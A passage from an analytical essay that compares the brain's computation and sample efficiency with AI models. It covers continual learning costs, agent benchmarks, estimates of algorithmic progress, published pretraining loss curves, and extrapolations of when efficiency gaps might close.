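Carlsmith points out that, besides performing enough operations, a machine matching the brain would need enough memory and enough bandwidth to move data between memory and processor. If each of the 10^11 parameters takes up one byte, producing 100 tokens a second for a single user requires reading 10^13 bytes a second. Data centres reduce this burden by processing many users' tokens together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them.

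### Sharing the cost of training

Every person has to learn separately. Raising a million people takes a million times one brain's lifetime compute, or about 10^30 FLOP. A developer can train a model once and copy it. If training takes 10^26 FLOP and a million copies are in use, each copy's share is:

10^26 / 10^6 = 10^20 FLOP

That is about what a brain performs in 28 hours. By age thirty, 100 brains together perform about 10^26 FLOP, so with more than 100 copies at work, training takes less computation per copy than one brain performs in those thirty years. A copy that ran nonstop for a year at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s would use about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if the developer replaced the model after that year, training would add only about a sixth to the computation each copy uses.

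Patel puts the same point in economic terms in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Training this person would make no sense, because they would reach retirement early in their education and, even once trained, could work on only one project at a time. A model can read all that code in one enormous training run and then work in billions of sessions, so its developer can waste a lot of computation and still make money. Patel takes the AI companies' revenue as a sign that training models for common tasks is worth a lot, even without human sample efficiency.

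The saving depends on how many copies need what the model has learned. Suppose teaching a model some skill takes 10^22 FLOP. Divided among a million copies, that is ten seconds of a brain's computation each. If only one copy needs the skill, the total for that copy is nearly four months of a brain's computation. The human labour of teaching the skill also has fewer users to pay for it. A commenter on Dwarkesh, Patel's website, argues that if every new skill takes hundreds of specialists to teach, progress depends more on recruiting them than on buying chips.

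Patel accepts that training in advance won't cover every job, because some involve daily problems that are far from anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

### Learning on the job

A new employee has to learn how the company's database is organised, which customers need careful handling and why last year's plan failed. Developers can't include such knowledge in the training data if nobody has written it down or the events haven't happened yet. A machine doing the same job has to learn while it works, so an inefficient learning algorithm adds to the compute needed to run it.

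*Sensi* (2026), which describes a game-playing agent, distinguishes three ways a system can adapt after release. The system can reason for longer about each problem, update its parameters, or store what it learns externally and add it to the prompt. All three methods use computation during operation. Lasting learning after release is called continual learning.

For parameter updates, a rough calculation shows when the cost would pass the brain's. Suppose the model with 10^11 parameters reads five new tokens a second and, for each one, trains on m tokens:

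FLOP/s = 5 × 10^11 × (2 + 6m)

The 2 counts the operations used for reading, and the 6m counts those used for learning. The worse the learning algorithm, the larger m has to be, because the model may have to go over new material many times. It may also need replay, which means training on older material alongside the new so that the updates don't damage what the model could already do. In *InstructReplay* (2026), three models learned from a collection of new text while training on roughly 8 to 10 replayed tokens for every new one.

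If m is 10, the model needs 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is about thirty times what reading alone takes but only 3% of the central estimate for a brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. It would reach that estimate at an m of about 330, for instance if it had to go over everything 33 times with that much replay. A model with 10^13 parameters would reach it at an m of 3, and one with 10^14 would need that much for reading alone. In this setting, a worse learner therefore does need more operations per second, but whether it needs more than a brain depends on its size and on how often it must repeat material.

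Replay can take much less compute than this. *From Weights to Features* (2026) compares several ways of protecting old skills during training. With a method that replayed only four stored sequences at one layer of the network, each training step took 1.3 times as long as it did without protection. With the slowest method, each step took 3.8 times as long.

Small networks can also learn from little data with little compute if the subject is narrow enough. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on about a thousand visual puzzles, including the test puzzles without their answers. The run took an hour and a half on one gaming chip. Such a chip performs on the order of 10^14 FLOP/s, so the run used about as many operations as a brain performs in ten minutes. The model solved 44% of the puzzles on the first ARC test but only 7% on the second. Faisal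 reports that a larger but still tiny model, with 76 million parameters, has since scored 35.69% on the second test's public leaderboard.

### What agents gain from experience

Realistic work is harder to learn from than puzzles. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and tracking disease outbreaks. Each is a series of problems that share a hidden structure, which an agent can discover only by working through them. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

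Strong agents could do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each one with no memory of the earlier problems. They then calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the prompt. Systems designed to manage memory mostly did worse.

| System | Gain | Cost per run |
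|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history in the prompt | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, whole history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole history in the prompt | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Extra computation did not reliably make up for poor learning. ACE cost about eight times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and gained half as much. Agents often kept early mistakes even when feedback showed their answers were wrong, and longer reasoning from a false belief won't necessarily correct it. The gain is relative to the highest possible score, so it doesn't show how much a person would have learned from the same problems. The newest model tested dates from April 2026, and Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that update parameters.

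Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) did test them, in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, on a model with 9 billion parameters. The model was given 109 tasks across four settings: bugs in one software library, chores in a set of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory and faulty queries to one database. It attempted each task 16 times. These attempts counted towards its score, and it could use what it learned from them on later tasks.

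| How the model kept its experience | Average success |
|---|---|
| It didn't | 28.8% |
| Updates that taught it to predict as it would after seeing a successful attempt or feedback | 27.1% |
| Updates by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Successful attempts kept in the prompt | 49.4% |
| Successful attempts in the prompt plus reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Keeping past attempts in the prompt was the best single method, and it also shortened the work. The model soon looked up almost no documentation for the apps, because earlier attempts showed how to use them. Good learning can therefore reduce the compute needed to run a model, although a longer prompt takes more compute to process. But the model also began to submit database queries without testing them first. Adding reinforcement learning largely restored this checking.

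A person would usually do such a task once. Producing a token takes two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six more, so 16 attempts with training take up to 64 times the computation of a single attempt without training. For the model that runs at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, doing this in the time of one attempt would take about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly more than the central estimate for a brain. If a machine needed a thousand attempts for everything it learned at work, as it might in ordinary reinforcement learning, it would need 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s by the same calculation, or about 80 times the central estimate for a brain.

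Price comparisons also suggest that updating parameters is expensive. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cost of one agent that learned by updating its parameters at about $9,900, compared with $200 to $290 for methods that left the parameters alone. The first figure is based on the cost of chips and the others on providers' prices per token, so the ratio is only approximate. Methods that leave the parameters alone can still generate a lot of text. In one setting, the method in *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) generated 19.2 million tokens to learn three sets of tasks in a row. But a model with 10^11 active parameters would need only about 4 × 10^18 FLOP to generate that many tokens, or roughly an hour of a brain's computation.

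Copies can also share some of what they learn at work. If a thousand copies work on the same software, one can learn the software's conventions and pass its notes or updated parameters to the rest. Sharing doesn't help with knowledge that only one copy needs.

### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

A system can also make up for what it hasn't learned by thinking for longer. ARC-AGI-3 is a good benchmark for observing this because its score doesn't count the reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the benchmark cost $18,817.

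The prices give a rough idea of how much reasoning that bought. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, which therefore cost $50. Suppose that the run covered 55 games, half of those not open to the public, and that all the money went on output. The model then wrote about 6.8 million tokens per game. OpenAI hasn't said how large the model is, but with 10^11 active parameters this comes to:

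6.8 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per game

In ARC Prize's tests, people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. In ten minutes a brain performs 6 × 10^17 FLOP on the central estimate, so the model used a little over twice as much. At 100 tokens a second, it would have needed 19 hours per game. To finish in ten minutes, it would have had to run at about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming it could do enough of its reasoning in parallel.

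These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, so the computation could be up to five times higher if much of the money was spent on new input. The computation also rises with the size of the model. Still, the same kind of model that needs a fiftieth of a brain's computation for routine writing may need at least as much as a brain to learn a small game at human speed.

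Much of the reasoning's length may come from poor memory rather than poor learning. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved under both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens when it could keep its earlier reasoning than when it could keep only its notes. Reasoning more before each move also reduced the total cost in some cases. With only notes, the run at maximum reasoning effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, while the run with no reasoning scored 35.2% and cost $49,791, presumably because it wasted so many moves.

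Better software around a model can also reduce the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a July 2026 system that scored 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, or about $120 a game. GPT-6 Astra cost $342 a game, assuming 55 games. Tycho can have a separate program built to simulate the game, then use it for planning. Its designers could study the public games beforehand, so the two costs are not strictly comparable.

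The table applies these results to different kinds of work.

| Kind of task | Does inefficient learning raise training compute? | Does it raise running compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Common and stable, such as translation or routine paperwork | Yes, unless the cost per example falls enough, but many copies share it | No |
| A rare skill that a developer can teach in advance | Yes, and few copies share it | No |
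| A short unfamiliar problem, such as a new puzzle game | Yes, because a model needs a great deal of text before it can learn from a prompt | Often, through longer reasoning, possibly to the brain's rate or above |
| Work in one place whose facts fit into notes or a prompt | Yes, for the same reason | Somewhat, through longer prompts and repeated mistakes |
| A skill that the system must build into its parameters while working | Yes, for the training before it starts work | Yes, and above the brain's rate if the network is very large or needs hundreds of attempts |

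## How fast has machine learning been getting more efficient?

How much computation a machine needs depends on how developers train it, and their methods keep improving. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute it takes to reach it each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) mentions an early example that used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the training compute, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

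To compare any two methods, suppose the old one needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance. Then:

FLOP needed by the new method = C / f(C)

The factor f(C) is called the compute-equivalent gain. It can depend on C, so a new method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 in small training runs and 100 in large ones.

This measures compute efficiency, which can improve while sample efficiency stays the same. If a new network design reaches the same loss with half the parameters and the same text, training takes half the computation, but the model has learned no more from each example. Sample efficiency can even get worse. Chinchilla counts as algorithmic progress because it beat Gopher with the same compute, but it trained on more than four times as much text.

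### Estimates for language models

In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared hundreds of language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the team estimated that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.5 each year. The estimate may be too high, because the most efficient models also tended to have the largest training budgets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger budgets. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might lower the total about tenfold, which would still be a factor of about 2 each year.

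Other estimates give similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every 6 months. The third estimate, based on the falling prices of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, implies that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality halves every 7.5 months. Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model without reducing the compute needed to train it, so the third estimate supports the other two less than it appears to.

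A newer estimate is considerably higher. It had to deal with the problem that benchmarks wear out: a test that was hard in 2020 can't distinguish the models of 2025, and GPT-2 would get zero on the tests that can. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of everyday reasoning, defines the zero point, with D = 0 and α = 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link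 their tests.

With all models on one scale, researchers can compare how much training compute a given capability required in different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute falls about sixfold a year. They describe their results as higher than earlier results but broadly consistent with them.

The sixfold figure is quite uncertain. A single number can't fully describe a model. For example, Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. The method also counts some gains from using more compute to answer questions as gains from training. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. It scores 0.74 higher than GPT-4o on this scale, which is more than the best models improve in a year (about 0.55), but some of that advantage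 comes from the extra tokens it uses on each question.

### Two changes that matter more in larger runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. From other studies, they judged that the changes they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

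Comparing models of different sizes revealed most of the missing gain. Before 2017 the usual network for language was the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can use every earlier token directly. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and at the training budgets of 2017 the estimated ratio is 77. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as training runs get larger, even if its design stays the same.

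The other important change came with Chinchilla. Developers had followed an earlier rule that put most of any increase in compute into larger models, and they now began to increase the text about as fast as the parameters. This also saves more compute in larger runs, though still less than a factor of ten over most of the range developers use. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The move from LSTMs to transformers provides a factor of 352, and the change in the amount of text provides a factor of 3.7. Together, they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

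The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. It is also unclear which developers followed the earlier rule. But the pattern is a good reason not to assume that yearly efficiency gains come from a stream of new inventions. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so an invention that helps more in larger runs will look like steady progress. The apparent rate also depends on the starting point. Efficiency kept rising for years after 2017 relative to an LSTM, but rose much less relative to an early transformer.

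None of this is good evidence that models need less data. One of the two big changes saved computation by using more text. The other, the transformer, may also have reduced the amount of text needed, but the experiments measured how much computation it saved.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

Most of these estimates end before the models of 2026. Late that year, two leading developers released rarely shared figures on newer models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models, beginning with GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure of progress and to base shared safety standards on it.

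OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own computer code. A model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave, at each point in the sample, to the token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o's loss was about 0.90, which is what a model would get by giving that token a probability of about 40% every time.

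Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological-anchors forecast, and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of roughly four to ten from METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where Cotra now works.

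Part of the break might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its vocabulary of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so a model can get better at predicting the text while its loss per token stays the same. The figures would then understate progress before 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

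Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The two companies measured loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

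Neither curve measures algorithmic progress directly, because that would require knowing how much computation each model took to train. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Better algorithms could explain the faster fall, and other companies' results suggest that training has become much more efficient. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for roughly half a million dollars. Anthropic's low training totals also suggest greater efficiency, but neither company's figures show what changed at OpenAI in February.

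Another possible explanation is that OpenAI began to train larger models again. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this, together with a backlog of research, should be the default explanation. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply all of that research in a few increasingly large training runs, using hardware it already had. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough time for even the largest training runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three or four months.

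A rough calculation supports this account, although it needs a guess. In the Chinchilla formula, if a developer always divides compute well between parameters and text, the removable part of the loss shrinks with compute as follows:

removable loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of GPT-4o's loss of 0.90 is removable. Suppose it is 0.50. Lowering the loss by 0.156 in a year then takes:

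(0.500 / 0.344)^(1/0.154) ≈ 11 times the effective compute

If budgets grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 12 a year, and the decline since February would be about normal. The earlier decline of 0.022 a year corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of only 1.3 a year. On these assumptions, the period before 2026 was the unusual one, when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved.

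The result depends heavily on the guess about how much of the loss is removable. If only 0.30 of it is, effective compute would have had to grow more than a hundredfold a year to produce the decline since February, and ordinary growth can't explain that. The exponents also come from experiments on web text, whereas OpenAI measured its loss on code.

AI systems may also be speeding up the research. METR examined this at Anthropic, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress but cited no decisive evidence.

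A plausible alternative is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores each accelerated once, because of large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's might just have done so later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on the index also began to rise about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor a year later. This argument concerns benchmark scores, though, so it can't explain a sudden fall in pretraining loss, which OpenAI measures before reinforcement learning begins.

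*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute more to pretraining soon, and that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made partly with AI, could come as early as 2027. For 2026, delayed research and unused hardware seem to best explain the timing, since both fit what Brockman said about Spud. AI may also have contributed, but it's impossible to tell from the published record how much.

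### Why other measures show no break in 2026

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026. If OpenAI's models had suddenly become much better at prediction, one might expect their benchmark scores to have started rising faster too.

In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible reason why scores could rise steadily while the loss curve bends. Besides pretraining, models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason, check their work or try again. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model that uses them better can score higher even if its pretraining loss is the same. OpenAI's models have relied on these two sources of ability to different degrees over the years. The steady rise could be explained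 if scores improved before 2026 mainly through better use of output tokens, and since then more through better pretraining. METR presents its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

The record before 2026 fits this explanation well. The table gives loss figures for four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the index, as Faisal reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
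|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but was less capable than either reasoning model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

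Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML might not have sped up because the test gives models little chance to benefit from working longer, although Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison.

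The loss curves don't show how much text each model trained on, which is the most important number for judging sample efficiency. OpenAI could have reached a lower loss by using more text, better text or a better learning method.

### Better data or better learners

Patel argues that developers have barely improved sample efficiency, and that better data accounts for most of their progress. Patel and Han (2026) tested the second claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. A recipe includes the network's design, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and settings such as the learning rate. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text.

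Loss is not useful for comparing models trained on different texts, so the comparison used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At a training budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, in that better data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

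The 2019 text, about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. A model trained on this selected text can reach the same score with fewer tokens, which looks like better sample efficiency even if the model learns the same way as before. Better text helps the developer, but it does not make the machine learn more like a person, who picks up a language from ordinary conversation.

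Patel and Han give reasons not to apply their ratio to the largest models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think better recipes matter more for making very large training runs possible than for saving computation. Without certain changes, training huge networks becomes unstable or runs out of memory. A test with 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit, and it will understate any method that saves more in larger runs, as the transformer did.

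A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to measuring how well the model itself learns. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that the shorter training times come mainly from using fewer FLOP rather than from faster software. With the text source and model size held constant, efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

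The more a study holds constant, the less progress it tends to find:

| Source of the estimate | What stayed constant | Yearly gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many benchmarks | 6 times |
| Ho's team in 2024 | Performance of language models | 2.5 times |
| The same estimate with Whitfill's correction | Performance of language models | 2 times |
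| Patel and Han, data and recipes combined | Score on easy tests, training budget | 1.9 times |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Loss, source of text, model size | 1.6 times |
| Patel and Han, recipes alone | Score on easy tests, training budget, text | 1.2 times |

The studies also cover different years and model sizes, so the differences between rows give only a rough breakdown. Even so, the sixfold figure is not the rate at which sample efficiency is improving.

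Even the last two rows measure operations, not data. To convert the 3.7-fold gain from better recipes, suppose developers use half of it (on a logarithmic scale) to shrink the model and half to train on less text, roughly as the Chinchilla formula recommends. Sample efficiency then improves by the square root of 3.7, or about 1.9 times, over six years. That is about 11% a year, so "barely improved" is a fair description. In the speedrun the model's size is fixed, so a reduction in operations has to come mostly from training on fewer tokens. Sample efficiency there may have improved by up to about 1.6 times a year, less whatever entrants gained by processing each token with fewer operations. They tuned their methods to one small model and one target, which probably makes progress look faster than it would in general use.

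These experiments cover public methods, and nobody outside the leading companies can repeat them with the methods those companies keep secret. Developers also weren't trying to use less text for most of this period. Researchers achieved the much larger savings on small collections once they made that the goal, but doing so took a lot of computation.

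## Can that progress be extrapolated to the brain's efficiency?

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the time it takes to close a gap is a ratio of two logarithms:

years = log(gap) / log(annual gain)

Training a leading model takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, although the largest models may have used more. The central estimate for a brain's lifetime compute is 10^24 FLOP, which is 100 times less. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The gap would close in 4.2 years at a threefold annual gain, or in 2.6 years at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

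The table repeats the calculation for the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range for the brain. It also includes the slower rate from the NanoGPT speedrun, a factor of 1.6 per year.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Gap from 10^26 | Years at 1.6 times a year | Years at 3 times | Years at 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 | 19.6 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
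| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the threefold rate, the estimate ranges from more than eight years to zero, depending on a property of the brain that nobody has measured. Starting instead from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining took only 10^25 FLOP, takes about two years off the first two entries in that column.

The rate is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues calculated theirs as

annual gain = e^(Δb / k)

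Here k is the capability a model gains when its developer multiplies training compute by e (about 2.7) without changing the method, and Δb is the capability that the best models gain in a year beyond what their extra compute explains. The annual efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k), which is about sixfold with k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297. But Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the result a lot. The three families separately give annual gains of 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50 times. The 100-fold gap would close in 14 months at 50 times a year, but would never close at 1, which means no improvement.

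### The gap in data

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on roughly 200,000 times as many words as a typical 20-year-old has heard. By the same formula, that gap would close in 11 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or in 7 years if it improves sixfold a year.

But those rates count operations, so they don't apply to data. Developers can save operations without making the machine learn more from each sentence. Training became much more compute-efficient between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet the gap between the amount of data the model was trained on and the amount a 20-year-old has taken in grew about a hundredfold, although the newer model can also do far more.

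Estimating when the data gap might close requires a rate of improvement in sample efficiency. The improvement in public training recipes suggests something like 11% a year, and at that rate a 200,000-fold gap would take 117 years to close. At 1.6 times a year, the highest rate the speedrun could imply, it would take 26 years. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because for most of that period hardly anybody was trying to train on less text. When Q Labs ran a contest with that goal, entrants cut the data they needed tenfold within weeks by using far more computation, but such a short burst doesn't establish an annual rate either.

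### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains of the past decade grow with the size of the training run. Part of the measured annual gain in efficiency may therefore come from training runs getting larger.

Suppose nobody invents a better algorithm for four years, while compute budgets keep growing fourfold a year. Efficiency measured against an old LSTM would still seem to improve, because the transformer's advantage is larger in larger runs. But a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would still take 10^26 FLOP four years later. The extrapolation requires a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, and bigger budgets alone can't reduce that amount.

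Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about 12% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that don't depend on the size of the training run. If only that share of a threefold annual gain carried over, efficiency would grow 14% a year, and the 100-fold gap would take 35 years to close.

That is probably too pessimistic. The transformer was a real invention, even if much of its value appeared later, and another like it could follow. Efficiency in the speedrun grew 1.6-fold a year even though the model stayed the same size. At that rate, closing the 100-fold gap would take about ten years. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate might differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. They assumed it was the same because they didn't have enough data to check.

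### Running out of easy gains

Researchers presumably find the easiest improvements first. Suppose efficiency grows 3-fold in the first year, but the logarithm of the gain then shrinks by a fifth each year, making the gain 2.4-fold in the second year and 2.0-fold in the third. The 100-fold gap then takes about eight years to close instead of four. The 10,000-fold gap never closes, because the yearly gains can never multiply to more than 3^5, or 243.

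Improvements have been getting harder to find for years, though, and the measured rates already include that effect. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that growth in research staff and computing power used to make up for it. The trend can continue only while those inputs keep growing. There is little sign so far that large savings have run out. Magic reportedly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining with about a fiftieth of the FLOP.

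### Efficient at what?

After 4.2 years at the threefold rate, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model as good as one of today's. The calculation doesn't predict when 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a machine that can do what a person does, unless today's models already can.

Current AI systems can do more than any person in some fields and less than a child in others. In breadth of knowledge, the comparison may already favour the machine. For open-ended work with a robot's hands, no known amount of training compute is enough with current methods, so there is no figure for the gap to put into the formula. If human-level ability in all areas took 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2026, the gap would be 10,000-fold and the formula would give 8.4 years.

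Another approach is to fix training compute at a brain's lifetime total, taken here as 10^24 FLOP, and estimate how quickly models would improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that with constant compute, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year on their scale. At that rate, models would improve by the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 every three and a half years. The uncertainty is again large. The rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the same improvement could take from ten years down to two. The scale also doesn't include human performance, so it can't be used to predict when models will match the brain's efficiency. A forecaster could still pick one skill, measure how well people do it, and track the compute that machines need to match them. That would give a separate date for each skill, and some of those dates have already passed.

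### Small steps and new algorithms

Byrnes thinks the brain runs an algorithm nobody has discovered. If he is right, the trend in deep learning could continue for years without leading to it, and then a discovery could close the gap at once.

Evidence on data partly supports this objection. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, better training methods reduced the amount of text a model needed by a constant factor but hardly changed the exponent β. If people learn with a larger exponent, the data gap widens as the required performance rises. If β were 0.5 for people and 0.28 for machines, the gap would grow 37-fold with each tenfold cut in the data penalty, and constant-factor improvements could fall further short of closing it.

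On the other hand, the trend includes large steps as well as small ones, such as the transformer, which replaced the leading design of its time, and reasoning models. When Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines to the capabilities of the best models, the slope rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, with the break in April 2024, a few months before reasoning models appeared. However, in simulations without any acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time. An average over inventions of this size may be a fair guide to the next decade if they keep coming, but a handful of past cases isn't enough to predict when the next one will arrive or whether it will resemble what brains do.

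### Beyond the brain

Progress need not stop at the brain's efficiency. The brain had to fit in a skull, run on 20 watts and grow from 750 megabytes of instructions, and engineers face none of these constraints.

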